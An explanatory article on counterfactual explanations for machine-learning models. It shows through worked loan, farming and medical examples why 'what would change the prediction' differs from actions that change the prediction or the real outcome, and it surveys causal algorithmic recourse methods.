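# Counterfactual explanations and recommended interventions: when "what would change the prediction" can guide action

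## What a counterfactual explanation says and what a recommendation must say

A counterfactual explanation is a statement about a predictive model. It gives a change to the model's inputs, usually the smallest, that would have produced a different output. A recommendation is advice to take an action because it should improve a real outcome or obtain a decision. People often mistake an explanation for a recommendation, since "with a higher income you would have got the loan" sounds a lot like "go and earn more". Individuals make this mistake with decisions about themselves, and some public health researchers make it when they suggest policies to governments.

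A predictive model is a rule for turning known facts about a case into an estimate of something unknown. The known facts are called features, such as an applicant's income, savings and age, or a country's vaccination rate and number of hospital beds. The estimate is called the output, and it is either a number (a 12% chance of default) or a class (will repay, will default). Developers usually fit the rule to records of past cases, rather than writing it by hand, so that its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The institution that uses the model then picks a cut-off, such as the predicted risk of default above which it refuses a loan. A model fitted this way tends to use any feature that helps predict the outcome, whether that feature causes the outcome, results from it or is merely correlated with it.

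*From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of explaining such a model by altering its inputs back to work by David Martens and Foster Provost, who looked for the words whose absence would stop a classifier from labelling a web page as adult content. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) applied the idea to decisions about people. In its example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered one at £45,000. The paper was about the EU's data protection law, and part of the method's appeal was that a bank could explain a decision without disclosing the workings of a model that might have millions of parameters. The paper gave such explanations three purposes: to help a person understand why the decision was made, to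 provide grounds for contesting it, and to show what could change to get a better result in future, "based on the current decision-making model". *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes the method as now the standard one in machine learning for helping people understand automated decisions and influence later ones.

### Searching for the smallest change

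Write x for the person's actual features, f for the model and y′ for the output one would like to see. Wachter and colleagues look for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the gap between the model's output on the altered input and the target. The second is the distance between the altered input and the original. The weight λ sets how heavily the first term counts, and the procedure raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. The search uses the same kind of optimiser as training, but it changes a single input and keeps the model fixed.

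The answer depends heavily on d, and d is a choice. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes feature by feature, each divided by how much that feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value on feature k and the median value. A change of 5 counts for much less in a feature that typically varies by 50 than in one that barely varies. Minimizing a sum of absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

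They tried this and two cruder distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT). For each student they asked what would bring the predicted grade to the average. For one student, whose predicted grade was above average, the search gave these answers:

| Distance | GPA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 3.7 | 48.0 |
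| Squared differences | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute differences, divided by the MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

All three answers are correct about the network, but none could serve as advice, because they all describe how to do worse, and one involves a negative GPA. The distance compares rows of data and doesn't account for the money or years a person would need to make a change.

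A single nearest answer may also be useless to the person who gets it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for several at once. Their method, DiCE, picks k altered inputs c₁ to cₖ that together minimise

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first two terms work as before, averaged over the k answers, except that the miss stops counting once a prediction is safely past the cut-off, so overshooting has no benefit. The new third term subtracts the determinant of K, a table of similarities with entries 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). The determinant grows as the answers move apart. For two identical answers, every entry is 1 and the determinant is 0. At a distance of 1 it is 1 − ½² = 0.75, and at a distance of 3 it is about 0.94. The third term therefore rewards variety,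 though less and less as the answers spread out.

DiCE also lets the user restrict the search, either by setting a permitted range for a feature or by listing the features that may change. *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*, a tutorial for the software, shows why this is needed. Its example model predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. For a 27-year-old man with a blue-collar job and a school education, an unrestricted random search found that the prediction would flip if he were 85 and had an associate degree. When the tutorial allowed only education, occupation, type of employer and working hours to change, the search returned a white-collar job, an associate degree and a 71-hour week. When it instead limited age and hours to sensible ranges, one answer was a master's degree, marriage and a job in sales. Such limits remove the most absurd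 answers, but they don't ensure that a person can carry out the rest. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still lists DiCE among the widely adopted baselines.

### Why the result is true of the model

Once the search succeeds, its answer is very unlikely to be wrong about the model, because the altered input has already been tested on the model itself. Mothilal and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods that explain a complicated model with a simpler one, which may differ from the original. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) formally require that putting the new values into the original input, with the rest unchanged, changes the class.

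A toy classifier from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows how far this guarantee reaches. The classifier takes three yes-or-no features and returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. The case to explain is (1, 0, 0), which gets a 0. Changing x₁ gives (0, 0, 0), which still gets a 0. Changing x₂ gives (1, 1, 0) and changing x₃ gives (1, 0, 1), which both get a 1. So the explanation is that the prediction would have been 1 if x₂ or x₃ had been 1. Anyone can check this against the eight rows of the truth table without knowing what the features stand for.

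Suppose x₃ records whether a loan applicant is a Capricorn. "Had you been a Capricorn, you would have got the loan" is now a true and provably minimal counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues make the same point with the same star sign. A person might trust someone for being a Capricorn, and a counterfactual about that belief can be true whether or not Capricorns are trustworthy. They call the nearest altered input the "closest possible world", a phrase from philosophy that can mislead here. In the formal treatment by Ignatiev and colleagues, a "world" is a data point, a row in the table of possible inputs.

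The guarantee also covers only one fixed model, so it lapses when the bank retrains that model. It doesn't single out one explanation either, because, as Huang and Grote point out, many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and which one counts as the smallest depends on a contestable measure of similarity.

### Three questions

Someone who wants to get from an explanation to an action may have any of three questions in mind:

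- **(A)** Which change to the input flips the prediction?
- **(B)** Which action flips the prediction?
- **(C)** Which action changes the real outcome?

In an example from *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022), A, B and C have different answers. A hospital wants to admit only visitors at low risk of having Covid, and a model predicts infection partly from symptoms. For a coughing visitor, the answer to A might be "no cough". An answer to B is to take cough drops, after which the model classes the visitor as healthy and the hospital admits them. Cough drops don't answer C because they don't affect the infection, but vaccination might. König and colleagues call a favourable output acceptance and a better state of the world improvement.

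A counterfactual explanation answers only A. According to *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020), such explanations tell people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". Even B requires knowing what else will change when the person acts, and the model does not contain that information. The usual search treats every feature as if it could change independently of the others, which is why *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) denies that the results translate directly into recommendations.

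A is enough, or nearly enough, for two of the three purposes that Wachter and colleagues had in mind, understanding a decision and contesting it. Both concern how the model treated a case already decided. Among the law students, the search found that one black student would have reached the average predicted grade with an LSAT score of 33.5 and a change of race to white. This is excellent evidence that the prediction depended on race, but it is useless as advice. Huang and Grote conclude that one explanation will rarely support both a complaint and advice, because the features that give grounds for complaint are mostly ones a person cannot change, while advice needs features that the person can change.

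The third purpose, acting to get a better result, requires an answer to B, and also to C if anyone cares about more than the decision. In public policy B is irrelevant, because a model's prediction of fewer deaths doesn't help a health ministry unless fewer people die.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that their method uses no causal model and in effect assumes that the features are independent of one another. They argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to lay people, and that independence is a reasonable assumption when a person is checking a file for errors. They also allowed that experts might need a causal model, for example to choose the medical intervention that will move a patient out of a risk group.

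### A small causal vocabulary

B and C are causal questions, and the usual language for them comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts with a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. In an invented version of the loan example, arrows run from health to income and repayment, because illness lowers earnings and also makes people miss payments for other reasons. Arrows also run from income to savings and from savings to repayment. Income and savings both have arrows to the model's prediction, because they are its two inputs.

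Savings, repayment and the prediction are all *downstream* of income, so changing income may change them too. Savings is a *mediator*, a variable through which income affects repayment. Health is a *confounder* of income and repayment, a common cause of both. It would make high earners more likely to repay even if income had no effect on repayment.

A *structural causal model* puts an equation behind each variable, saying how its causes and some unobserved factors produce it. For savings the equation might be

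savings := 0.2 × income + U

where U stands for everything else that affects a person's savings, such as thrift or an inheritance. The sign := marks a direction. Raising income raises savings, but a gift paid into the savings account leaves income where it was.

An *intervention*, written do(income = £45,000), replaces the equation for income with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. This removes the arrow from health to income. In this example, people the bank observes earning £45,000 are healthier than average, which partly explains their good repayment record, but raising somebody's pay to £45,000 does not improve their health. A model fitted to past records estimates how likely people with a given income are to repay, P(repay | income), which can therefore differ from P(repay | do(income)).

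A *causal counterfactual* describes what would have happened to a particular person if something had been done differently. König and colleagues set out Pearl's three steps for computing it. For an applicant who earns £30,000 and has £8,000 saved, the first step uses these facts to recover the unobserved part of savings, U = 8,000 − 0.2 × 30,000 = £2,000. The second step makes the intervention, do(income = £45,000). The third runs the remaining equations with U unchanged, which gives savings of 0.2 × 45,000 + 2,000 = £11,000. In the counterfactual explanation, the model was tested on an income of £45,000 with savings still at £8,000. The causal counterfactual has the same income but savings of £11,000, so the model's predictions for the two may differ.

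This notation makes questions B and C precise. To answer B, we compute the person's features after do(a), where a is the action, and check whether f gives a different output. To answer C, we compute P(Y = 1 | do(a), x), the probability of the good outcome Y for a person who had features x before acting. The model f does not appear in this expression.

### Two senses of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" adds to the confusion because two fields use it for different tasks. Shmueli and colleagues compare its use in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments and policies, with its use in explainable AI. In both, they write, a counterfactual is an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue or unrealised. Causal inference fixes the "if" in advance (a drug, an advertisement, a new policy) and estimates the "then", whereas explainable AI starts with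 a different prediction as the "then" and searches for an "if" that would produce it.

The "then" parts also differ. In causal inference, the "then" is what would have happened in the world. Nobody can observe it, because a patient who took the drug cannot also have gone without it. Researchers therefore estimate averages over groups and rely on assumptions they cannot fully test: the treatment means the same thing for everyone, one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, no unmeasured common cause links treatment and outcome, and every kind of person could have ended up with or without the treatment. They report standard errors and run robustness checks. In explainable AI, the "then" is a model's output, which researchers can find by running the model again. The main assumption is that the model is fixed and returns the same output for the same input. Researchers judge the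 counterfactual by how close it is to the original input, how few features it changes and how realistic it looks.

A counterfactual explanation can therefore be certain about one individual, but only because it describes the model. Causal inference usually offers an average with a margin of error. It is easy to confuse what would change the prediction with what would change the outcome. Early in their paper, Shmueli and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations "provide prescriptions for action", but a few pages later they warn that the models behind them may lead people to make "causally ineffective feature changes". The search that produces the explanations does not rule out such changes.

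## Acting on one feature when others change with it

To find an action that flips a prediction (question B), a person has to work out what else the action will change. Karimi and colleagues study this step as part of algorithmic recourse, the actions someone can take to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Before them, Berk Ustun and co-authors had tried to make explanations more usable by replacing distance with a measure of how hard the changes are to make, and by ruling out impossible changes, such as getting younger. Their method still searched for the easiest set of changes δ for which the model gives a different output on x + δ, and advised the person to make those changes.

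Karimi and colleagues find two assumptions behind this advice. The first is that a person can produce the altered input by acting directly on each feature that differs. For example, if the altered input has $5,000 more in the bank, then depositing $5,000 produces it. The second is that a nearer input is always easier to reach. Both are reasonable if every feature changes independently. If features affect one another, a person can still reach the altered input by holding all the other features fixed, but that may take effort that the distance doesn't include.

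### A loan and a rice paddy

In the paper's main example, a bank's model adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so the score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000. With the other feature unchanged, the model would approve the loan if the salary were $100,000 (33% more) or the balance were $30,000 (20% more).

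Now suppose that people save 30% of their salary, so that

balance := 0.3 × salary + U

where U again stands for everything else that affects the balance. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to the balance as well, and the new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000. A raise of about 13% is enough. An applicant who held out for $100,000 would end up with a balance of $32,500 and a score of $262,500, far more than the bank requires.

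Distance is a poor guide to effort here. An applicant with a salary of $85,000 and a bank balance of $28,000 is further from the starting point than one with $75,000 and $30,000, because both features have changed. But the applicant had to work only for the raise, and the balance rose as a result. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each deliberate change by the feature's range in their simulated data. By that measure, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the bank balance directly.

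The downstream change helps the loan applicant, but such changes can also do harm. In the other example, a farming team wants a better yield from its rice paddy, and its main choice is where to put the paddy. Suppose the explanation is that the model would have predicted a good yield at a higher elevation. Moving the paddy 100 metres uphill also puts it in air about 1°C cooler, so the prediction may not change at all.

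Karimi and colleagues give no formula for the paddy, but an invented one shows how this can happen. Let the score be elevation in hundreds of metres plus temperature in °C, with a cut-off of 25. A paddy at 200 metres and 22°C scores 24. The counterfactual explanation is an elevation of 300 metres, because 3 + 22 = 25 if the temperature stays the same. But if temperature falls by 1°C for every 100 metres, a real field at 300 metres is at 21°C and still scores 24, as does a field at 1,000 metres.

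Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a case between these two. A lender approves a cash loan if income exceeds spending by at least 1 unit, and the applicant has an income of 1 and spends 0.5. The counterfactual explanation is that the loan would be approved if income were 0.5 higher and spending stayed the same. But people who earn more also spend more, by α for each extra unit of income, so income actually has to rise by 0.5/(1 − α). That is 1 unit if α is 0.5, and 2.5 units if α is 0.8. If α is 1, people spend all of any raise, so no raise is large enough.

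Suppose a score has weight w₁ on the feature a person changes and weight w₂ on a downstream feature, which changes by b for each one-unit increase in the first. Raising the first feature by one unit then adds w₁ + w₂b to the score, but the explanation includes only w₁.

| Example | Direct effect per unit (w₁) | Effect through the downstream feature (w₂b) | Total | Change in the explanation | Change needed |
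|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 1 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 2.5 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Income and spending, α = 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rice paddy, invented numbers | 1 | −1 | 0 | 100 m | no change is enough |

The model contains w₁ and w₂ but not b, so nobody can tell from the model alone whether an explanation overstates the change needed, understates it, or gives one that will never work.

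### When a person can follow the explanation literally

Karimi and colleagues state the condition exactly, as their Proposition 3.1. Take the features that differ between the person's record and the explanation, and suppose the person sets those features to their new values and does nothing else. In general, the person ends up with exactly the features in the explanation, and so is guaranteed the new prediction, if and only if the features they set have no downstream features. (Downstream features that the person also sets don't count.)

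A feature that the person doesn't act on can change only if one of its causes changes. If the features the person changes don't affect any others, the rest stay the same, and the new record is the altered input that the search already tested on the model. If the changed features do affect others, those will usually change too, and the new record is one that the search never tested.

"In general" allows for cases where a downstream feature happens not to react to a particular change, for instance because it moves only in large steps. Karimi and colleagues set such cases aside as rare. When the "only if" condition is not met, success is not guaranteed but is still possible. The applicant who held out for $100,000, for example, got the loan with a balance that appeared in no explanation.

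In the loan example, the applicant can follow the $30,000 explanation literally because the balance doesn't affect any other feature. The applicant can't do the same with the $100,000 explanation, because salary does affect another feature. As a corollary, a person can follow every counterfactual explanation literally if no feature affects any other. Karimi and colleagues consider this case unrealistic because the bank would have to build its model entirely from unrelated features. A bank could limit its advice to features that don't affect others, but then it could never suggest getting a better job or a second job.

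An intervention chosen this way is guaranteed to change the prediction only while the model and the causal equations stay the same, and even then it may not change the outcome. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who open dummy credit card accounts, which raises their credit score but makes them no more likely to repay.

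### Searching over actions instead of inputs

Karimi and colleagues therefore propose a different search, which they call recourse through minimal interventions. It looks for the cheapest action whose consequences flip the prediction:

minimise cost(a) subject to f(xₐ) ≠ f(x)

Here xₐ stands for the person's features after action a, including everything that changes downstream. To compute xₐ, the method uses Pearl's three steps for causal counterfactuals. For the loan applicant, the whole search goes like this:

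1. Infer the unobserved factors. A balance of $25,000 on a salary of $75,000 means that U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. Apply the do-operator. For do(salary = s), fix the salary at s and leave the savings equation alone.
3. Recompute the downstream features. The balance becomes 0.3s + 2,500.
4. Check the prediction. The score is s + 5 × (0.3s + 2,500) = 2.5s + 12,500, which reaches $225,000 at s = $85,000.
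5. Minimise the cost. Do the same for do(balance = b), which works from $30,000, and for setting both features, then keep the cheapest action that works.

With more features, the third step runs through the diagram from causes to effects. If the unobserved factors simply add to each equation, every feature that the person does not set follows the rule

new xᵢ = old xᵢ + gᵢ(new causes) − gᵢ(old causes)

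where gᵢ is the part of the equation that depends on the feature's causes. A feature whose causes haven't moved keeps its old value.

The action this search finds never takes more effort than acting on a counterfactual explanation that works, because that action is one of the candidates. But the search can be slow, since n features give 2ⁿ sets to try. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee, 2025) avoids this search by leaving every causal equation in place and altering the unobserved factors instead. Its method looks for an input that gets the desired prediction and whose features and unobserved factors are both close to the person's own. The method still needs complete knowledge of the equations.

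The do-operator cuts a feature off from its usual causes, which is wrong for an applicant who borrows from family and keeps saving. Karimi and colleagues handle such cases with additive interventions, which leave the usual causes in effect. Suppose the applicant gets a raise to $80,000. Saving lifts the balance to $26,500, and borrowing another $2,500 brings the score to 80,000 + 5 × 29,000 = $225,000. Writing this plan as do(balance = $29,000) would make it look like a $4,000 effort, although $1,500 comes from ordinary saving. Some actions can only be additive, such as an insulin injection, which adds to a patient's insulin without switching off the body's own regulation of it. Other actions change several features at once, such as taking a new job, which may alter both income and length of employment, and Karimi and colleagues leave these for later work.

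One test of the method used German credit records with four features: gender, age, amount of credit and repayment period. Age could only go up, and the repayment period could change only as a consequence of other changes. The model classed one man of 32, with $1,938 of credit over 24 months, as a risky customer. The nearest counterfactual explanation was that he would have been acceptable at 38. The intervention that took the least effort was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which also shortened the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort than waiting six years. Across 50 people with unfavourable predictions, acting on the explanation took on average 39% more effort than the minimal intervention for a logistic regression model, and 65% more for a decision tree.

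The direction of these results was certain in advance, because the minimal intervention cannot cost more. The experiment adds only the size of the saving, which depends on a cost measure that weighs a year of waiting against dollars of credit, and on causal equations fitted by linear regression and then treated as true. Nobody acted on the advice, so the experiment did not test whether it would work.

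### When nobody knows the equations

*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes structural causal models as the standard way to represent causality in recourse research. In practice, a bank does not have such a model, and Karimi and colleagues call this the main limitation of their approach.

Small errors can matter a great deal, because minimising the cost leaves the applicant exactly at the cut-off. If people actually save 28% of their salary rather than 30%, the applicant who gets a raise to $85,000 has a balance of $27,800 and a score of $224,000, and the bank refuses the loan again.

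More data would give a better estimate of the savings rate, but it can't guarantee recourse for an individual. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* proves that when an action affects other features, recourse can't in general be guaranteed without knowing the true equations, whatever the amount or type of data.

A pair of models from Plečko and colleagues shows why. The action could be taking a course to get the required test score of at least 1. In both models, people who haven't taken the course score U, which follows a bell curve centred on 0. People who have taken it score 1 + U in one model and 1 − U in the other. Since U and −U are equally common, both models produce the same spread of scores with the course and the same spread without it, so even a randomised trial could not distinguish them. Yet for a person who scored 0.5 without the course, one model gives a score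 of 1.5 with it, and the other gives 0.5 again.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* offers two methods that aim for a high probability of success instead. One assumes that the unobserved factors add to each equation and follow a bell curve. Rather than fit a single equation for each feature, it uses a Gaussian process, a statistical tool that averages over the many curves the data allow. Each action then leads to a range of possible model outputs, and it qualifies only if

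average output ≥ 0.5 + γ × (standard deviation of the output)

where 0.5 is the cut-off and γ sets the safety margin. A larger γ moves the person further from the edge, at a higher cost.

The other method estimates the average output for a group instead of predicting the output for the individual. The group is everyone who matches the applicant on all the features the action would not change, and the estimate assumes they all take the action. This avoids assumptions about the form of the equations, but the action has to suit the whole group, so it usually takes more effort.

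The team tested both on a simulated loan problem with seven features, also modelled on German credit data. Because they had written the true equations themselves, they could check how often the recommended actions really flipped the prediction:

| Source of the causal equations | Success, linear classifier | Success, neural network | Success, random forest | Average cost, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
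| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Single linear fit | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Single flexible fit | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian process | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

With the linear classifier, the single linear fit recommended actions that took, on average, only slightly less effort than the right ones, yet four in five of them failed. This would be expected if most applicants ended up just short of the cut-off. The Gaussian process avoided the problem by recommending actions that took about 14% more effort than the true minimum. In a smaller simulation where the unobserved factors were not simply added terms in the equations, the Gaussian process succeeded 95% of the time, and the method that averages over similar people succeeded 100% of the time. Both methods take the causal diagram as given and assume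 no hidden confounders.

### When circumstances change between attempts

The three-step calculation also holds a person's unobserved factors fixed while they act. Plečko and colleagues question this with the example of a student who fails an exam and retakes it two weeks later. The score is

score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where office hours counts as 1 if the student went to them and 0 otherwise, and the pass mark is 1. The student did not go and scored 0. If everything else stays the same, going to office hours raises the score to 1, and the student is certain to pass. But only ability is likely to stay the same. If stress and sleep vary afresh, the chance of passing is 50%. If students are also more stressed and sleep worse before a retake, by one standard deviation each, the chance falls to about 14%.

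Plečko and colleagues suggest that institutions keep records of the same people before and after they act on a recommendation. Such records show how far a person's unobserved factors carry over from one attempt to the next. Without them, an analyst can only try a range of assumptions and see how much the answer changes. The records cover only people whom the model turned down, and the analysis has to account for that. They are also scarce. The researchers had data on 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit, but they had to simulate both the before and after records to test their methods for learning from them.

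### When nobody knows which way an arrow points

The methods so far assume that the causal diagram is known, even if the equations are not. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, since several diagrams often fit the same data equally well. In its mortgage example, the data fit both a diagram in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each diagram fails under the other. An applicant who changes both savings and debt gets the mortgage under either diagram, with slightly more effort.

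Li and colleagues turn this into two methods. The strict method accepts an action only if it works under every diagram that fits the data. The relaxed method accepts an action if it works under a set share of those diagrams, such as 80%. In simulations with three features, the strict method found an action for about 91% of people, and 99% of those actions flipped the prediction.

With 20 features in a chain, both methods did much worse. Among 1,000 simulated people, the strict method found an action for 341, and 251 of those actions worked. The relaxed method found one for 436, but only 184 worked. Twenty diagrams fitted the data, so the 80% rule allowed an action to fail under up to four of them, and the true diagram could be among those four. All 436 actions had passed a fresh check against the fitted causal models, so a lender who didn't know the true diagram would have had no warning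 that more than half of them would fail.

The strict method can leave a lender with almost no advice to give. In a simulated loan study, it found an action for 94% of applicants when they could raise their savings directly. The share fell to 20% when they could change only their education, income or loan amount, and to 2% when the researchers also treated it as uncertain whether income affects savings or savings affect income.

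*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) listed partly known diagrams and hidden confounders as problems for future research. Li and colleagues have made progress on the diagrams, but they, like Plečko and colleagues, still assume that no unmeasured common cause links the features. Li and colleagues point out that if there is one, the true diagram may not be among the candidates.

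## Changing the prediction versus changing the outcome

The methods in the previous section look for an action that flips the prediction (question B), but such an action can leave the real outcome unchanged (question C). A model uses whatever features help it predict, and some of the most useful are effects of the outcome, such as the symptoms of an infection. Changing an effect doesn't change its cause. Other features accompany the outcome without causing it. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of an insurer's model that uses whether a car is a minivan, since minivan owners tend to drive defensively. A reckless driver who buys a minivan gets a better prediction without driving more safely.

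### An infection and its symptom

In the hospital example from the first section, a visitor used cough drops to get past a Covid screening model. Some invented numbers show how much the prediction and the outcome can differ. Of 1,000 visitors, 100 are infected. A cough is present in 80% of infected visitors and 10% of uninfected visitors.

| | Infected | Uninfected | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
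| Cough | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| No cough | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |

A model fitted to these visitors predicts a risk of 47% for someone who coughs and 2.4% for someone who doesn't. For a coughing visitor, the counterfactual explanation is that the predicted risk would have been 2.4% without the cough, which is correct. The visitor takes cough drops, and the prediction duly falls to 2.4%. But the chance that this visitor has the infection is still 47%, because cough drops don't remove a virus:

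P(infected | no cough) = 2.4%

P(infected | do(no cough), coughing before) = 47%

The 2.4% applies to people who had no cough to begin with. The model makes the same prediction for people who suppressed a cough, because its only input is "no cough" in both cases.

Suppose the hospital admits anyone with a predicted risk below 5%. Without cough drops, it admits 830 visitors, 20 of whom are infected. If everyone with a cough takes cough drops, it admits all 1,000, 100 of whom are infected. To reduce infections, people have to act on a cause of infection, for instance by getting vaccinated before they are exposed to the virus.

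### Medical readings as goals

Medical models rely heavily on the effects of disease, because doctors use those effects to make diagnoses. In *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, Nahar, Siam and colleagues (2026) built an eleven-feature model that classified about 94% of its test cases correctly. One feature is ST-segment depression, a dip in the electrocardiogram that can appear during exercise when the heart muscle is short of blood. To explain what counterfactuals are for, the paper describes a patient whose prediction would change from high to low risk if ST depression fell from 1.8 to 0.4 and LDL cholesterol fell by about 30 mg/dL. The paper presents these changes as "specific goals" for a doctor and patient to discuss, if they are medically possible.

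Lowering LDL cholesterol can help because it is a cause of heart disease, although the model doesn't estimate by how much. ST depression is a sign that the disease is already there. If a treatment restores the blood supply, the reading should improve, which gives the doctor evidence that the treatment worked. But the reading may also improve if the patient stops the exercise test early, even though the arteries are as narrow as before. A target of 0.4 for ST depression also doesn't help the doctor choose a treatment.

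Nahar and colleagues do warn that counterfactuals should respect causal and feasibility rules, and that people can't change some features directly. The counterfactuals their software produced were even less suitable as advice. For one high-risk patient, all three changed the patient's sex, and one also lowered the maximum heart rate to almost four standard deviations below average, about 40 beats per minute in this dataset. None of them changed ST depression. Nahar and colleagues recommend using such results to audit the model, and considering only clinically viable changes for treatment.

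Alalawi (2026) is more cautious in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*. The study's models predict the stage of liver disease from age, sex and ten blood markers, using records of 615 people. Alalawi ran DiCE with age and sex fixed, so it could change only the markers, which Alalawi calls modifiable. The markers do change over time, but several mainly reflect the state of the liver. Albumin, for example, is a protein the liver makes, and its level falls as the liver fails. An infusion of albumin would raise the reading without repairing the liver.

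Some of the suggested changes were the opposite of what happens during recovery. To move one patient from predicted cirrhosis to the less severe hepatitis class, the search raised albumin by 3.6 standard deviations, but it also raised the liver enzymes AST and GGT by 2.7 and 2.2, and these normally fall as a liver recovers. To move the patient to the healthy class, it raised bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver clears from the blood. Alalawi notes that the rise in albumin matches what happens after successful antiviral treatment, but interprets the enzyme changes as movements towards the model's decision boundary. Alalawi also states that the outputs "are not treatment recommendations" and that nobody has validated them clinically.

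Antiviral drugs clear the virus in about 95% of treated patients, and the enzymes AST and ALT typically return to normal within two weeks. So the effective action is to take the drug, and the enzyme levels improve as a result. A search over the model's twelve features could not have suggested treatment, because none of them records it.

### Searching for improvement instead

König and colleagues designed improvement-focused causal recourse (ICR) to answer question C. The method looks for actions that lead to improvement (a good real outcome, Y = 1) rather than just acceptance. For a person with features x, the chance that action a leads to improvement is

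γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after acting | do(a), x)

ICR looks for the cheapest action that reaches a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%:

minimise cost(a) subject to γ(a) ≥ 0.95

Minimal interventions have the same form as ICR, but their constraint is on the prediction. ICR's constraint is on the outcome, and it penalizes every action, so it recommends acting only on causes of the outcome.

Given a full structural causal model, the method adds the outcome as another variable and estimates γ using Pearl's three steps. Nobody knows the person's true outcome before they act, since an applicant whom the bank refused might have repaid. The method therefore does the calculation twice, once assuming a good outcome and once assuming a bad one, and weights the results by the predicted probability of each. If only the causal diagram is available, the method instead averages over similar people and assumes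 no unmeasured common causes.

ICR doesn't require that the action flip the prediction. König and colleagues argue that such a requirement would be redundant whenever the model recognises the improvement, and would otherwise withhold useful advice because of the model's limitations. They offer a guarantee of acceptance instead. If people act only on causes, and there are no hidden common causes, the relationship that an optimal model has learned between features and outcome still holds afterwards. The average score of the people who take the action is then equal to γ. (When ICR tailors its estimate to an individual, this requires a special predictor that also takes into account the person's features before they acted.)

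The guarantee follows from this average. Nobody's score can be above 1, and nobody whom the model refuses can have a score above the cut-off t. If η is the share of people accepted, then

γ ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × t

which rearranges to

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With a cut-off of 0.5, an action with a 95% chance of improvement is guaranteed to lead to acceptance at least 90% of the time, and an action with a 75% chance at least 50% of the time. This guarantee doesn't cover cough drops, because they break the relationship between coughing and infection that the model depends on.

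König and colleagues tested ICR in four simulated settings, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In three settings, the model used features that were effects of the outcome, and counterfactual explanations and minimal interventions got people accepted but improved almost nobody's real outcome. In a simulation of hiring programmers, both methods recommended only changes to an applicant's profile on GitHub, a code-sharing website, such as making more commits (saved changes to code). ICR recommended getting a degree or work experience. In the fourth setting, every feature was a cause of the outcome, so minimal interventions did lead to improvement, but only about half the time, because they changed features only enough to reach the 50% cut-off.

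| Method | Average cost of the advice |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 1.8 |
| Minimal interventions | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| ICR | 4.2 to 4.3 |

Improvement therefore took more than twice as much effort. But ICR's advice remained almost equally effective when the researchers replaced the model with another of similar accuracy, while people who had followed the lower-effort advice were unlikely to be accepted. All of these results rely on correct causal knowledge, which the researchers had only because they wrote the simulations.

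### Telling gaming from improvement

An action that changes the prediction but not the outcome is often called gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference by comparing average outcomes before and after people respond to a model f:

I(f) = average Y after people respond − average Y before

If I(f) is above zero, the model encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Intuition is a poor guide to which of the two a model encourages. For example, Miller and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality doesn't raise productivity, though it sounds as if it would.

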